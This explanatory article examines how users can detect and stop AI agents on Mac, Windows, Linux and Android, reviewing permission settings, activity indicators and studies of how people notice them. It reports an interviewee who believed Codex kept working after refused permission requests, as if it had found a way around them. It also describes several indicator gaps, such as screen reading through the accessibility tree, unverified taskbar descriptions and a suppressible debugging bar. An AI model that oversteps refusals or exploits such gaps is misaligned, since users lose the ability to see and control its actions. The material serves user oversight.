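Developers of backup software and assistive technology can apply for an entitlement, a special right that Apple attaches to an app, so that new installations keep the simpler steps. Apple said that apps it already knew about would keep their existing behaviour for now without an entitlement.

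Permissions that users granted before the update stay in force. Someone who gave an agent Full Disk Access in the summer of 2026 will not see the new explanations, and would probably have to withdraw the permission and grant it again to limit the agent to a few folders. The new design therefore helps least the people who have already given agents the most access, unless they review their existing permissions.

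A third beta on 30 November added a feature called Private Folders. According to Pandey (2026) in *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps*, it lets an app request access to particular sensitive folders instead of the whole disk. macOS also shows users how many emails they could be exposing, according to AppleInsider's *macOS Private Folders tells you how much you risk* (2026).

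On 7 December 2026, Apple gave developers a release candidate of macOS 27.3, which will be released to the public as the final version if no more bugs turn up, according to MacRumors' *macOS Golden Gate 27.3 Release Candidate Now Available for Developers* (2026).

### Praise and complaints

Many Mac users had feared that Apple would remove Full Disk Access, and the beta relieved some of them. John Gruber, who writes the Apple blog *Daring Fireball*, thought the changes gave people more control over their Macs. Viticci argued that the changes might help agents spread, since someone who does not trust an AI company with the whole disk can now give its app access to only a few folders.

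Developers were more critical. Tsai complained that in the second beta an app could neither tell macOS which folders it needed nor find out which ones the user had allowed. It had to explain in its own instructions which boxes to tick. Private Folders appears to fix at least the first problem. Kevin Grant, another developer Tsai quotes, doubted that apps would handle every combination of allowed and forbidden items, or that users would understand what they were choosing. This also matters for detection, because an agent that unexpectedly cannot open a folder may fail silently or look for another way to get the same information.

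Tsai also wanted a read-only option, which Apple has not provided. A user who wants an agent to read their invoices must therefore let it change them too. If a file later turns out to be wrong, the user can't rule out the agent based on its permissions.

Viticci was also somewhat sympathetic to an objection about competition. Apple's built-in assistant, Siri AI, has comparable access but does not go through the same steps or appear in the Full Disk Access list. A user who treats that list as complete will therefore overlook it.

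### Android, Linux and Windows

Android requires consent to screen capture much more often than macOS does. Since Android 14, an app has to display the system's consent dialog before each capture session. On recent versions, the user can usually choose to share either one app or the whole screen. When a recording starts on an Android phone, somebody has normally agreed to it moments before.

An Android app can control other apps as an accessibility service, which stays on once the user enables it in the settings, until they turn it off. Such a service can read the text and buttons on the screen, and some can take screenshots. An agent that works this way does not need the capture dialog, so it may have been reading the screen even if no dialog has appeared recently.

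On Linux, the permissions an app needs depend on the display system. Under X11, the older system, any program in the user's session can generally read the whole screen and send clicks to other windows without requesting permission. Wayland, which has replaced X11 on most major desktops, does not give ordinary programs these abilities. Instead, an app requests a screen-sharing session through a portal, a service between apps and the desktop. The desktop opens a dialog where the user picks a display or window, and the app receives a video stream of only that source. An app needs the user's approval through a separate remote-desktop portal before it can send keystrokes and pointer movements.

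Portal consent can last for one session, for as long as the app is running, or until the user withdraws it. In the last two cases, the desktop gives the app a token that lets it resume without a new dialog. An agent with lasting consent can therefore start again unannounced, much as it could on a Mac. Programs can also bypass the portals. Some Wayland desktops let programs capture the screen through other interfaces, and a program outside a sandbox can often read and press buttons through the Linux accessibility system without any prompt.

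Windows is the least restrictive system, as an ordinary desktop program can take screenshots and send clicks and keystrokes to other programs without the user's consent. The main restriction is that a program cannot send input to another that runs with higher privileges, such as an installer started as an administrator. Microsoft's newer capture interface includes a picker for choosing what to capture, but desktop programs can still use the older methods.

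As a result, Windows has no complete list of the programs that can read the screen or control other apps. A user has to start with the programs that are installed and running, and assume that any of them could. Agents in Microsoft's experimental agent workspace are more constrained, since each has to ask for access to the user's main folders, but other companies' agents don't have to use the workspace.

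### Alerts when an app reads the clipboard

Agents often move information by copying and pasting it. If an agent works in the user's own session, it normally shares the user's clipboard, which may hold a password or a bank account number. Reading the clipboard does not change it, so the user would not know that the agent had read it unless the system showed this.

Since Android 10, only the app the user is working in and the keyboard app can ordinarily read the clipboard. Since Android 12, a short message also appears when an app reads something the user copied in another app. The iPhone began displaying a similar message in 2020, and since iOS 16 it has asked for permission when an app tries to read the clipboard and the user hasn't chosen to paste. Apple announced a comparable alert for the Mac in 2025 and included it in macOS 15.4 as a preview that developers could turn on for testing.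 Windows lets ordinary desktop programs read the clipboard without an alert.

Clipboard alerts are among the few permission signals tied to a particular action. They name the app and appear when it reads the clipboard. However, they are designed for apps that read the clipboard without the user pasting. An agent with permission to control the computer can press the paste shortcut in another program, and the system may then treat this as an ordinary paste by the user.

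### Auditing an agent's permissions

Suppose the owner of a small firm finds that a supplier's bank details have changed in the accounting program on their Mac, which runs macOS 27.2. They use a desktop agent to file invoices and wonder whether it made the change, so they open Privacy & Security in System Settings.

| Setting | What the owner finds | What they can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
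| Screen recording | The agent is on | The agent can read windows, including covered ones | Whether it captured the accounting program, and when |
| Device Control and Data Access | The agent and a window-arranging tool are on | Either one could click and type in the accounting program | Whether either of them did |
| Full Disk Access | The agent is off and Terminal is on | The agent's app lacks this permission, but programs started from Terminal may have it | Whether an agent has run in Terminal |
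| Automation, which lets one app send commands to another | The agent may control Mail | The agent can tell Mail to open or send messages | Which commands it has sent |

The list shows that macOS currently lets the agent operate the accounting program, so the agent could have changed the bank details if it already had the permission that day. System Settings does not show when the owner granted it, but a log of permission changes may, if the Mac has kept one. The window-arranging tool is also on the list, so it is another possible cause. The owner may have installed it years ago and forgotten about it.

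The entry for Terminal can also cover an agent such as Claude Code, because macOS generally attributes what a command-line program does to the terminal app that started it. The agent can then use Terminal's permissions without having an entry under its own name. This is common among technical users. Moren, for example, found that he had given Full Disk Access to three apps on his MacBook Air, including Terminal.

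An agent that is off or missing from the list may still have had access. Tsai still hears from customers whose apps have asked for a permission and then failed to appear in the list, and the developers who tested macOS 27 found that a switch could appear off while the access worked. These faults are probably uncommon, and Apple may have fixed some of them. The change could also have come from somewhere these settings do not cover. If the accounting program keeps its data online, an agent on a cloud machine or a colleague using a browser could have edited the supplier's record.

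The owner should take a picture of each list before switching anything off, because the settings show only the current permissions. They can then withdraw access from the window-arranging tool if they no longer use it. To find out who changed the account number, they will have to check the accounting program's history and compare the time of the change with the agent's log.

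## Signals that an agent is active now

The Mac's privacy settings show the firm owner what an agent could do, but not whether it is active at that moment. An activity indicator can show this while the agent is working, without the owner opening any settings.

Either the operating system or the agent's own app may draw the indicator, and this affects how far the user can rely on it. Suppose an agent is entering invoices in a window behind the user's letter, and its app is meant to draw a second pointer over the accounting program. If the developer left the pointer out, or a bug put it in the wrong place, the agent's clicks would still work. The operating system's screen-recording icon doesn't depend on the agent's developer in this way, but an operating system can only show activity that it detects and that its designers chose to report. Most systems show when a program is recording the screen,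 but few show when it is typing into another program.

### Recording icons on the Mac

macOS displays small coloured dots in the menu bar, next to the icon for Control Center. Apple's *Use Control Center on Mac* lists orange for the microphone, green for the camera and purple for recording the system's audio, plus an arrow for location. Only one dot appears at a time, so a green dot may hide the fact that the microphone is also on. The user can open Control Center to see which apps are responsible.

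The purple dot also appears when an app records the screen, according to BGR's *What That Purple Dot On Your MacBook Screen Is Trying To Tell*, although Apple's guide mentions only audio. Doron asked on Apple's developer forum where this use of the dot is documented, and the reply referred him to a different forum (*Sequoia 15.1 new screen recording (purple) indicator in Control Center*).

An app can trigger the purple indicator by capturing only part of the screen. Bartender, a program that tidies the menu bar, can trigger it just by reading the menu bar, and Bartender's *macOS purple menu bar item* says that users cannot hide the indicator. The indicator may stay on after the capture ends. One user in *KM engine is capturing your screen; a new icon for Sonoma?* (2023), a thread about the automation program Keyboard Maestro, saw it disappear after 20 to 30 seconds. An agent that takes a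 screenshot before every click could therefore keep the indicator on for much of a task.

Apple lists no indicator for reading the accessibility tree, so an agent could probably use the tree to read every amount in an accounting program without the purple dot appearing. According to MacStories, Codex works mainly this way and takes screenshots only as a fallback.

macOS also marks the title bars of windows that an app captures. A developer of Rewind, an app that takes regular screenshots, complained in *SCScreenshotManager puts artifacts in window title bar* that the marks flickered constantly in every window. Another developer found the marks inconsistent. In *Why does the macOS window sharing indicator appear for some windows*, they report that some windows never get one, particularly those with a custom title bar. When an agent works in a covered window, the mark is likely to be covered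 too.

A purple dot can appear when no agent is at work. In *WindowManager Screen Recording Purple dot appears on application changes*, a user saw one whenever they switched apps, and the program responsible was part of macOS. A program's name can also mislead. In *Worried About Screen Recording Permission Appearing After macOS Tahoe 26.1.0 Update?*, alancypher (2025) noticed a flashing sign in the menu bar and found an entry called "System Monitoring" in the screen-recording settings. Another user traced this entry, which sounds like part of macOS, to Teramind, which employers use to monitor their staff.

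Hiding the camera and microphone dots on a Mac takes some effort. Apple's *Hide privacy indicators on external displays in macOS* describes a command that removes them from an external display while an app fills the screen. The command works only after someone restarts the Mac in recovery mode, so an ordinary app could not run it unnoticed. The dots also still appear on the main display.

### Recording icons on Windows, Linux and Android

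Windows draws a yellow border around a window or display that a program captures through the newer capture interface. Some programs can get permission to leave the border out, and the older capture methods never draw one. A program may therefore be reading the screen even when the user sees no border.

*Add remote access indication and control* (Ådahl, 2018) gave GNOME, a widely used Linux desktop, a single icon for remote desktop, screen casting and remote control. An agent that requests remote control through GNOME's portal should trigger this icon even without requesting screen capture. But the icon looks the same in all three cases, so the user cannot tell whether a program is capturing the screen or clicking on it. A later change, GNOME's *remoteAccess*, keeps the icon visible for at least five seconds, which gives the user a chance to see it when a program captures the screen only briefly.

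GNOME leaves the icon off under the older X11 display system. According to a comment in a copy of the source code hosted by CentOS, GNOME cannot detect every kind of screen sharing on X11, so the icon might give "a false sense of security". Wayland has a smaller version of the same problem, because a program that presses buttons through the accessibility system bypasses the portal and does not trigger the icon.

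Recent versions of Android show a small label, called a chip, at the top of the screen while an app records or shares the screen. According to Google's *Android’s Agentic Future*, a notification chip that the user can't dismiss also stays there while Gemini operates an app on its virtual display. This chip is present when Gemini taps and types as well as when it reads the screen. However, according to Google's *Android Computer Control*, only assistants installed by the phone's manufacturer can use the underlying framework. Another company's agent that works as an accessibility service would not use the framework, so the chip would probably not appear for it.

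Google is preparing a more general sign called Android Halo. Sharma (2026), in *Google shares more details about Android Halo and how it'll work*, describes a fixed place in the status bar where Gemini or another agent can report progress, ask questions and deliver results. Android Authority compared it to the camera and microphone indicators in August 2026, when Google was promising to release it later that year. Halo may be less reliable than a camera indicator, which appears because an app has opened the camera, since an agent may have to report its own work for Halo to show anything.

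### Notices about programs in the background

macOS displays a notification when an app installs something that can run in the background, for example each time the user logs in. The notice appears once, at installation. If an agent installs a job that files invoices every night, the user may see one notice in March and none for the nightly runs that follow.

macOS 26 introduced a warning that appears when the user quits an app and some of its processes keep running. The user can allow this once, allow it always or force the app to quit. Apple detects these cases by rules of thumb. heise's *Even more warning dialogs* reports that testers of the first beta found the warning irritating. It appeared for Apple's own Mail and for a firewall that is supposed to run all the time. A user who gets tired of the warning and chooses "always" for an agent's app will not see it for that app again.

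macOS 27 has a quieter sign that stays visible. When an app keeps running after the user quits it, the black dot under its icon in the Dock turns grey, and pointing at the icon shows the words "Running in Background". Hall, in *macOS 27 Golden Gate makes it clear when apps are sneakily running*, gives Google's Gemini app as an example. The grey dot means that a process exists, and the process may be entering payments or just waiting for a keyboard shortcut. An agent that runs from a terminal has no Dock icon of its own, so it would not get a dot.

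### Pointers, notifications and tabs

Codex draws an extra pointer for each app it operates on the Mac. The pointer takes its colour from the user's wallpaper and wiggles while the model is thinking. It gives the user more information than any recording icon, because it shows which window the agent is using and roughly where it is clicking. If another window covers that one, though, the pointer may be hidden too.

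The second pointer is also optional, so its absence is no evidence that an agent is idle. Bridge, which is developing a rival agent, calls the pointer "visual theater" in *macOS can support two cursors at the same time* because the clicks work whether or not an app draws anything. Bridge has an interest in playing down a competitor's feature, but its technical point is correct.

When Claude Code controls the screen from the terminal, it notifies the user. Anthropic says macOS displays "Claude is using your computer · press Esc to stop" the first time Claude uses the computer in each turn, and a second notification when Claude is done. Depending on the user's settings, the first notification may disappear after a few seconds, while Claude may keep working for several minutes. This version of Claude Code also makes the user's other apps disappear from the screen, and a user who was away when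 the first notification appeared would have to notice that instead.

In a browser, an agent's extension can put its tabs in a coloured, labelled group so the user can find them. When an extension attaches to Chrome's debugging interface, which lets it click and type in web pages, Chrome displays a bar across the top of the window with the extension's name and a notice that it has started debugging the browser. Few users would connect the word "debugging" with an agent's actions, such as paying a bill. The extension can't remove the bar, but someone can suppress it with an option when starting Chrome.

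### Agents on the Windows taskbar

Microsoft combines the two approaches on the Windows taskbar, where Windows draws the sign and the agent's app supplies its content. *AI Agents are coming to Windows 11 taskbar* (Windows Latest, 2025) describes a working agent appearing as an icon, like a minimised app, with badges such as a yellow exclamation mark. When the user points at the icon, a small window shows what the agent is working on.

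Under Microsoft's *Windows.UI.Shell.Tasks namespace*, which documents an experimental interface for developers, the process works as follows:

1. The app creates a task and gives it a title, a subtitle and an icon.
2. It supplies a list of completed steps and a description of the current one.
3. It sets the state to running, paused, needing attention, completed or failed.
4. Windows displays this information until the app or the user removes the task.

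This interface does not compare the description with what the agent is doing. If an app reports "Sorting invoices" while the agent is emailing them to a stranger, the taskbar will show the app's description. An app can also run an agent without creating a task, or remove the task while the agent continues, because removal doesn't change the task's state.

Microsoft began testing the feature with Researcher, an agent that writes reports. Microsoft's *Announcing Windows 11 Insider Preview Build 26220.7523* (2025) lists a fault in which Researcher may seem unresponsive if the user clicks its icon while it is working, so the user could easily conclude that it had stopped. The wider release began in April 2026 and accepts agents from other companies, but it is off by default, according to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft adds AI agent support to Windows 11*.

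### "Someone else is still using this PC"

In the preview of Microsoft's agent workspace, a shutdown warning that wasn't designed for agents could indicate that one was active. If a user tried to shut down or restart during an active Copilot Actions conversation, Windows could warn that "someone else" was still on the PC and might lose unsaved work.

Windows has long shown this message when a second person is logged in. The workspace runs in its own session under its own account, so Windows treated the agent as another user. The warning was accurate in that sense, and Windows displayed it without any involvement from the agent's app. But "someone else" suggests a human. On a family computer, the user would probably think a relative had forgotten to log out, and someone living alone might suspect an intruder.

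The warning appeared only at shutdown, possibly hours after the agent had started, and did not mention Copilot or the task. An open conversation was enough to trigger it, so it didn't show that the agent was active at that moment. Microsoft advises users to close the conversation or quit Copilot from its system tray icon. If Microsoft removes the warning without replacing it, users will lose one of the few signs, though a confusing one, that did not depend on Copilot's own window.

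### A dashboard behind other windows

An accurate signal is useless if the user doesn't look at it. Gölles (2026), in *AI Works Where Your Hands Already Are*, describes running a group of agents on a Mac with a web page that showed which one was working and which was waiting for an answer. The page kept ending up behind a dozen other windows, and a question an agent asked in the morning could still be waiting there hours later.

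Gölles moved the status to an icon in the menu bar. The icon fills in while an agent is working, and a number beside it shows how many questions and proposals need a decision. Pointing at the icon opens a band across the screen with a card for each agent. The agents gained no new abilities, and the icon shows only information that was already on the page.

The number is useful for answering questions but could mislead someone trying to detect activity, because zero means only that no agent needs Gölles. Several may still be changing files. Only the filled icon shows that something is running. The icon may also be out of sight, since macOS normally hides the menu bar when an app fills the screen, and Apple lets users choose which items the bar contains. Gölles's account covers one person's setup, so it does not establish how well a menu bar icon would work for others.

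### Four kinds of action

Suppose the agent reads an invoice on the screen, types the amount into the accounting program, saves a copy in a folder and sends it to the firm's accountant. On a Mac, reading the screen may produce a purple dot, but macOS has no live indicator for the typing, saving or sending. Apple's *Allow apps to control other apps on Mac* describes a switch in the settings, but no indicator that appears when one app controls another.

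The table covers signs that appear without extra software while the agent is acting. It leaves out permission prompts and anything that only the agent's own app shows.

| Action | macOS | Windows | GNOME on Wayland | Android |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the screen | Purple dot for capture, but none listed for the accessibility tree | Yellow border with the newer capture interface, unless the program may omit it | Sharing icon if the program uses the portal | Chip during screen capture or Gemini's automation, but not normally for an accessibility service |
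| Sending input to another app | None | None | The same sharing icon, if the program uses the portal | Chip when Gemini operates an app |
| Changing files | None | None | None | None |
| Using the network | None that identifies the program | None that identifies the program | None that identifies the program | None that identifies the app |

GNOME comes closest to having a general indicator for input, but it covers only programs that go through the portal. Android's chip is easier to notice but covers far fewer agents.

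Operating systems have a practical reason not to report every file change or network connection. Ordinary programs make thousands of them, so the icon would always be on. Other software sometimes reports some of this activity. If the invoice folder is in OneDrive, Microsoft's file-storage service, the OneDrive icon may show that a file is uploading. A firewall can prompt the user the first time a program connects to the internet. Neither reliably identifies the agent, because an agent may send the invoice through the user's usual email program, which the firewall already allows.

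In February 2026, Microsoft's *Strengthening Windows trust and security through user transparency and consent* announced plans for Windows to prompt users about sensitive access and to hold agents to higher standards of transparency. A prompt would help when an agent first seeks access, but it would not show the user when an agent that already has permission is changing files.

### Stopping an agent whose window is hidden

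A user who notices an unwanted action needs a way to stop it quickly. Claude's desktop app has a stop button, which Anthropic says interrupts Claude immediately. If the app is behind another window, the user has to bring it forward first. Typing a correction is slower, because Claude reads it only after finishing the current action. That could be too late if the action is sending a payment.

When Claude is controlling the screen through Claude Code, the user can press Esc in any app to stop it. Claude Code intercepts the key press before it reaches the app underneath, so a malicious instruction can't use it to dismiss a dialog box. The user has to know about the key, and the notification that mentions it may have disappeared by the time they need it.

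Gemini's stop control is easier to find. Google puts "Stop task" in the notification, so the user doesn't have to open the chat or the live view first.

On GNOME, the control is in the system menu at the top of the screen. Ubuntu's *Share your desktop* tells users to click "Screen is being shared" and then "Turn off". In Ådahl's original design, this closed every active session, so stopping an agent could also end the screen sharing in a video call. Turning off sharing cuts off the agent's access to the screen, but the agent's process may still be able to run shell commands.

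On Windows, developers can add buttons to an agent's taskbar card, but the interface doesn't require a stop button. A user might remove the card and assume this cancels the task, but it only removes the indicator. On macOS 27, users can right-click an app with a grey dot and choose "Stop Running in Background" to end the process.

If the user can't reach any of these controls, they can end the agent's process in Activity Monitor on a Mac or Task Manager on Windows. Withdrawing the agent's control permission should prevent further clicks, but not shell commands or actions through connectors. Neither step stops an agent on a cloud machine, which the user has to stop through the provider's app or website. Afterwards, the user should check the accounting program, because the agent may have stopped between changing a supplier's account number and changing it back.

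## Whether people notice

A user can stop an agent only after noticing that it is active. Researchers began studying whether people notice active cameras and microphones before they studied the same question for agents. Those earlier experiments give a rough idea of how often people notice a small sign while busy with something else.

### Webcam lights

Portnoff, Lee and colleagues tested whether people notice the light beside a laptop's webcam (*Somebody's Watching Me?*, 2015). The 98 participants believed the study was about how people carry out tasks on a computer. Each spent 10 to 15 minutes reading, writing an essay, playing a game or watching a video. At a random moment after the first five minutes, the webcam recorded for ten seconds and its blue light came on. The participants then took a short test on paper while still sitting in front of the laptop, and the webcam recorded them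 again.

Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything unexpected had happened. For the computer task, 28% mentioned the light or the webcam. When the researchers showed a list of possible events, 45% said the light had come on. The recordings support the higher figure, since 46 of the 94 people who let the researchers use their video had looked at the camera. Hardly anyone noticed the light during the paper test, by any measure.

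The lower figure is probably the better guide to everyday use, because users don't get a list of things an agent might have done. Users also have to understand what the sign means. Of the 44 participants who picked the light from the list, 20 did not also pick the option that the webcam had started recording. In a separate survey of 492 webcam owners, 19 had seen their light come on when they were not using the camera, and 18 of them attributed it to normal behaviour or human error.

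In a follow-up experiment with 81 people, 37 were shown only the light and 44 were also shown a large red camera symbol. The symbol blinked across the full screen for three seconds, then shrank into a corner and blinked there for another seven.

| Sign | Task | Mentioned it without prompting | Picked it from a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light, first experiment | On the computer | 28% | 45% |
| Light, first experiment | On paper | 0% | 5% |
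| Light, follow-up | On the computer | 16% | 41% |
| Light, follow-up | On paper | 3% | 5% |
| Light and red symbol, follow-up | On the computer | 66% | 93% |
| Light and red symbol, follow-up | On paper | 41% | 59% |

The symbol made people notice something, but there is no evidence that it helped them understand what they had noticed. During the computer task, 25% of those who saw the symbol said the webcam had started recording, compared with 38% of those who saw only the light. The groups were too small to rule out chance as the reason for this difference. Some participants remembered only red arrows or flashing shapes.

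Like someone writing a letter while an agent works in a covered window, these participants had a task of their own and did not expect the sign. An agent may be active for much longer than ten seconds, giving the user more chances to notice. However, everyone who looked at the camera during the computer task did so within four seconds of the light coming on, and most did so at once. If people react mainly to the change, a dot that stays on for half an hour may add little after the first few seconds. The recordings were too short to test this.

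### The dot on an Android phone

*An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Privacy Indicators* (Guerra, Scalabrino and colleagues, 2023) came closer to studying hidden activity. In the study, 122 Android users carried out everyday tasks in simulated versions of popular apps on their own phones. The app used the camera while participants posted a tweet in one task, and the microphone while they looked for a song in another. Neither task required this access, and the only possible sign of it was Android's coloured dot, which was displayed to each participant in one of the two tasks.

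After the researchers excluded two people who reported camera or microphone use they could not have seen, 120 cases remained in which the dot was the only sign. Participants correctly identified the activity in six of them (5%), even though the researchers had explained the dot beforehand along with other Android features. Participants whose own phones already had the dot did only slightly better, at 4 out of 33. A background in computing made no measurable difference.

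Distraction explains only part of this. After each task with the dot, the researchers showed participants screenshots, including one with the dot visible, and let them change their answers. Only 10 of the 114 who had missed the hidden activity then picked the right screenshot. The others no longer had a task to distract them but still did not connect the dot with the question.

*(In)visible Privacy Indicator* (2024) found a much higher rate, with 63.6% of 44 participants recognising Android's standard indicator when an app used the camera. The difference may come from what the participants were doing, what they expected or how the researchers asked. Guerra and colleagues used a demanding test, counting an answer as correct only if the participant also identified when the app used the camera or microphone. Neither figure applies directly to an agent indicator.

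The 2023 team also designed a more prominent notice that named the app, showed a red camera or microphone icon, and added pulsing red bands at the sides of the screen. In a second experiment, 38 people identified the hidden activity in 27 of 38 cases with this notice and in 4 of 38 with the ordinary dot. They may have been looking out for both indicators, since they had seen them in a tutorial and some had taken part in the first experiment.

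A notice that names the agent and its action would therefore probably work better than a dot. But this one stayed on the screen for five seconds each time, and an agent may click hundreds of times while filing invoices. A notice for every click would make the computer unpleasant to use, so designers would have to reserve such notices for a few important actions, such as changing a supplier's bank details.

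Whether people notice an indicator may depend as much on what they are doing as on its design. Guerra, Milanese and colleagues, in *Visual Attention and Privacy Indicators in Android* (2024), tracked the eyes of 29 university students as they took quizzes and played games on their phones. A privacy indicator appeared for eight seconds during each task. On average, students looked at the standard Android icon for about one second during a quiz and not at all during a game. They looked at a pulsing disc for about two seconds during a quiz and a fifth of a second during a game.

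These measurements are rough. The researchers tracked the students' eyes with the phone's camera, so they counted any look within 250 pixels of the sign, and they discarded 40 of 174 observations. The standard icon also appeared in the first quiz, before the students had settled into the tasks. Portnoff's team, by contrast, found no reliable difference between reading, writing, playing and watching. Even so, someone concentrating on a fast task will probably miss a small sign at the edge of the screen.

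### Permission prompts and habituation

A permission prompt interrupts the user and requires an answer, so it is much harder to miss than an indicator dot. But people can answer it without reading it, especially if they have seen many like it. Psychologists call this habituation, the weakening of a response to something that happens repeatedly.

Early versions of Android listed an app's permissions when the user installed it. According to Guerra and colleagues, Felt and colleagues studied these lists in an internet survey and a laboratory, and concluded that they did not help most users make correct security decisions. Android later moved many requests to the moment when the app first needs access. *I do (not) need that Feature!* (Prange, Knierim and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on these newer prompts, which found that people still accept most of them but are more likely to refuse a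 request they did not expect. This is mildly encouraging for detection, since a prompt from an agent the user did not know was running would be unexpected.

Prange and colleagues also studied what happens after people grant permissions. For two weeks, an app on the phones of 132 Android users checked every two hours for permission changes and asked users why they made them. People often withdrew several permissions in a short time, mainly from apps that they rarely used or that could do their main job without them. An agent that someone uses every day needs its permissions to work, so it would probably keep them through an occasional clear-out. The study did not involve agents, and Android itself may have withdrawn some of the permissions.

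*Let the Agent Do It?* combines interviews with 18 software practitioners and a larger survey. Of the 107 respondents who answered questions about agents' permission requests, 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skimmed them, and 21% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their diligence in such surveys, so the true share may be higher. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests.

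About three quarters of the same respondents said they were more careful when an agent asked to write or delete files or gain higher privileges, and nearly two thirds said they were more careful when a request was unexpected. An agent could still cause harm through a request that looked routine. If it asks to update a supplier record 20 times a day, the user has little reason to examine the one update that changes an account number.

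Users of Claude Code approve 93% of its permission prompts, according to a figure the paper cites. Most of those requests may deserve approval, so the figure does not prove that users have stopped reading them. The paper also cites a more revealing experiment by Yan, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Some of the actions went beyond what the agent should have done, and a person had explicitly approved most of those.

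A lack of prompts can also mislead people. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex while using a mode that was supposed to ask for permission. The requests eventually stopped, but Codex kept working. The interviewee believed Codex had found a way around the refusals, and could not tell whether its new approach complied with them. A user who was doing something else might have assumed that Codex had stopped.

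### Automation complacency

A user who notices a sign may still not think it worth checking what the agent is doing. Automation complacency is the decline in checking when a system is usually right. Concern about it dates back at least to 1983, when Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in "Ironies of automation" that automating routine work turns people into supervisors while taking away the practice they need to step in when something fails. Dissanayake and colleagues cite this paper and later research in which reliable automation led people to monitor the system less.

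Checking less can be sensible. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in one of every 200 invoices, and a firm's owner spends a minute checking each invoice and catches half of the mistakes. The owner then spends 400 minutes for every mistake caught. That is too long to catch a lunch receipt in the wrong folder, but perhaps not to catch a large payment to the wrong account. Complacency becomes a problem when people check less than the stakes justify and do not realise it.

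The owner does not know the agent's real error rate and has to judge it from the mistakes they find. If they miss half, the agent will seem to make half as many mistakes as it does, which gives them a reason to check even less. When the agent works in full view, they may happen to notice an odd click. They have fewer such chances when it works in a covered window or a separate session, so they may become complacent faster. Researchers would still have to test this prediction.

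People who use AI regularly describe the first part of this process. One of the 12 people Dissanayake's team interviewed checked the AI's work at first, then decided it was doing well and thought, "I can offload this. Let it do it." Another became more careful again after an AI cited a nonexistent article. In the survey of software practitioners, 32% said they paid less attention once an agent had performed reliably several times.

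### Silent defects in an agent's code

The controlled experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues (October 2026) measured how well people check an agent's work when nothing seems wrong. Each of the 36 participants had a coding agent write six short functions in Python. Two were correct, two contained a silent defect that passed the automatic checks participants had to run, and two contained a defect that made the checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

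Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. (One of the 72 planned tasks produced no usable result.) In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, or 79%, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they succeeded. Asking users how confident they are in their review of an agent's work would therefore reveal little about whether they have found its mistakes.

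Most people who missed a defect had checked something. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than run the required checks, but often they only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to review its own code. One task was to write a function that calculated a customer's balance, and the agent's version ignored refunds. Testing it with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed this, because the balance should then be zero, but testing it with a cancelled charge would not.

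Participants produced evidence that could expose the defect in 35 tasks. They recognised the problem in 30 of those tasks but did not understand what the evidence meant in the other five.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. On the successful tasks, they also spent more of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Success rates were higher among participants with more Python experience, ranging from 17% for the six beginners to 57% for the seven advanced programmers, but were not associated with experience using AI agents. Someone who delegates accounting work every day may not get better at spotting accounting errors unless they also know the accounts.

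Overall, an obvious failure did not seem to make participants more careful afterwards, since they found roughly 40% of the silent defects whether these came before or after a visible failure. But the timing seemed to matter. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between. That one success may have been enough to restore their trust in the agent.

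This result is the most striking in the study, but also one of the least certain. With only 11 tasks, one more success would have doubled the rate to 18%. Even if the tasks were independent, 1 success in 11 would be compatible with a true rate as high as about 41%. The real uncertainty is greater because the tasks came from only six people, and tasks by the same person are not independent.

Task difficulty also complicates the comparison. Participants resolved 75% of the defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest, and the two groups did not get the same tasks. If the group with a correct task in between got harder defects, it would have done worse even if it was just as vigilant. The researchers still found a difference after adjusting for each task's average success rate, but they had too few cases for the adjustment to rule out this explanation, and they describe the result as suggestive.

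Participants in this experiment had several advantages over someone whose agent works out of sight. They knew the agent had just acted, had its code in front of them, and were asked to judge whether it was correct. Four of every six tasks contained a defect, far more than most people would tolerate from an agent they used daily. However, one participant said that the tasks felt unimportant and that they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher. The 39% is therefore not an estimate of how often people would find a mistake in hidden work, where they would first have to find out that there was something to check.

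### Watching an agent use a website

People who watch every step can still miss what matters. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied this on websites with dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate people into choices they might not otherwise make. A typical example is a box already ticked to share the user's data. Each of 22 participants completed eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used a web browser, in eight others.

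The supervision was partly simulated. Participants watched a recording of Operator that showed its plan in one panel and its actions in another. They could pause the recording, approve by letting it continue, or disagree by skipping it. Everyone judged the same agent behaviour, but they could not take over and correct a mistake as they might in real use.

Supervision often led to better results than working alone. Tang and colleagues write that it helped in 14 of 16 tasks, but their table shows that the rate of avoiding the manipulation was higher in 10, the same in four and lower in two. For the pre-ticked box, the rate rose from 33% to 80%. Each figure is based on about 11 people, so small differences are weak evidence. Participants often avoided a manipulation without recognising it, because they stopped the task when Operator did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling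 through them.

Some of the avoidance was also due to Operator itself. When the researchers tested it without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the 16 dark patterns and paused to ask the user in the other five. Those five were the only tasks in which fewer than 90% of supervised runs avoided the manipulation. Participants almost always examined the agent's action when it asked for confirmation, but they could approve it without noticing the dark pattern. In one task, where a website made people believe they had to create an account, only 25% of supervised runs avoided the manipulation.

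Participants tended to look only at what the agent had chosen. Two checked only the tab it had opened and missed manipulated alternatives in other tabs. One said the agent had clicked on a product and "I did not even see other ones." Participants reported noticing no dark pattern in 66% of tasks where they supervised the agent, compared with 59% of tasks they did alone. Eight described switching back and forth between the two panels, often missing actions because the screen changed so quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

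These people had agreed to supervise and had nothing else to do. Someone who opens a live view of a hidden agent for a few seconds while writing a letter would probably notice less.

### Why people skip the agent's reasoning

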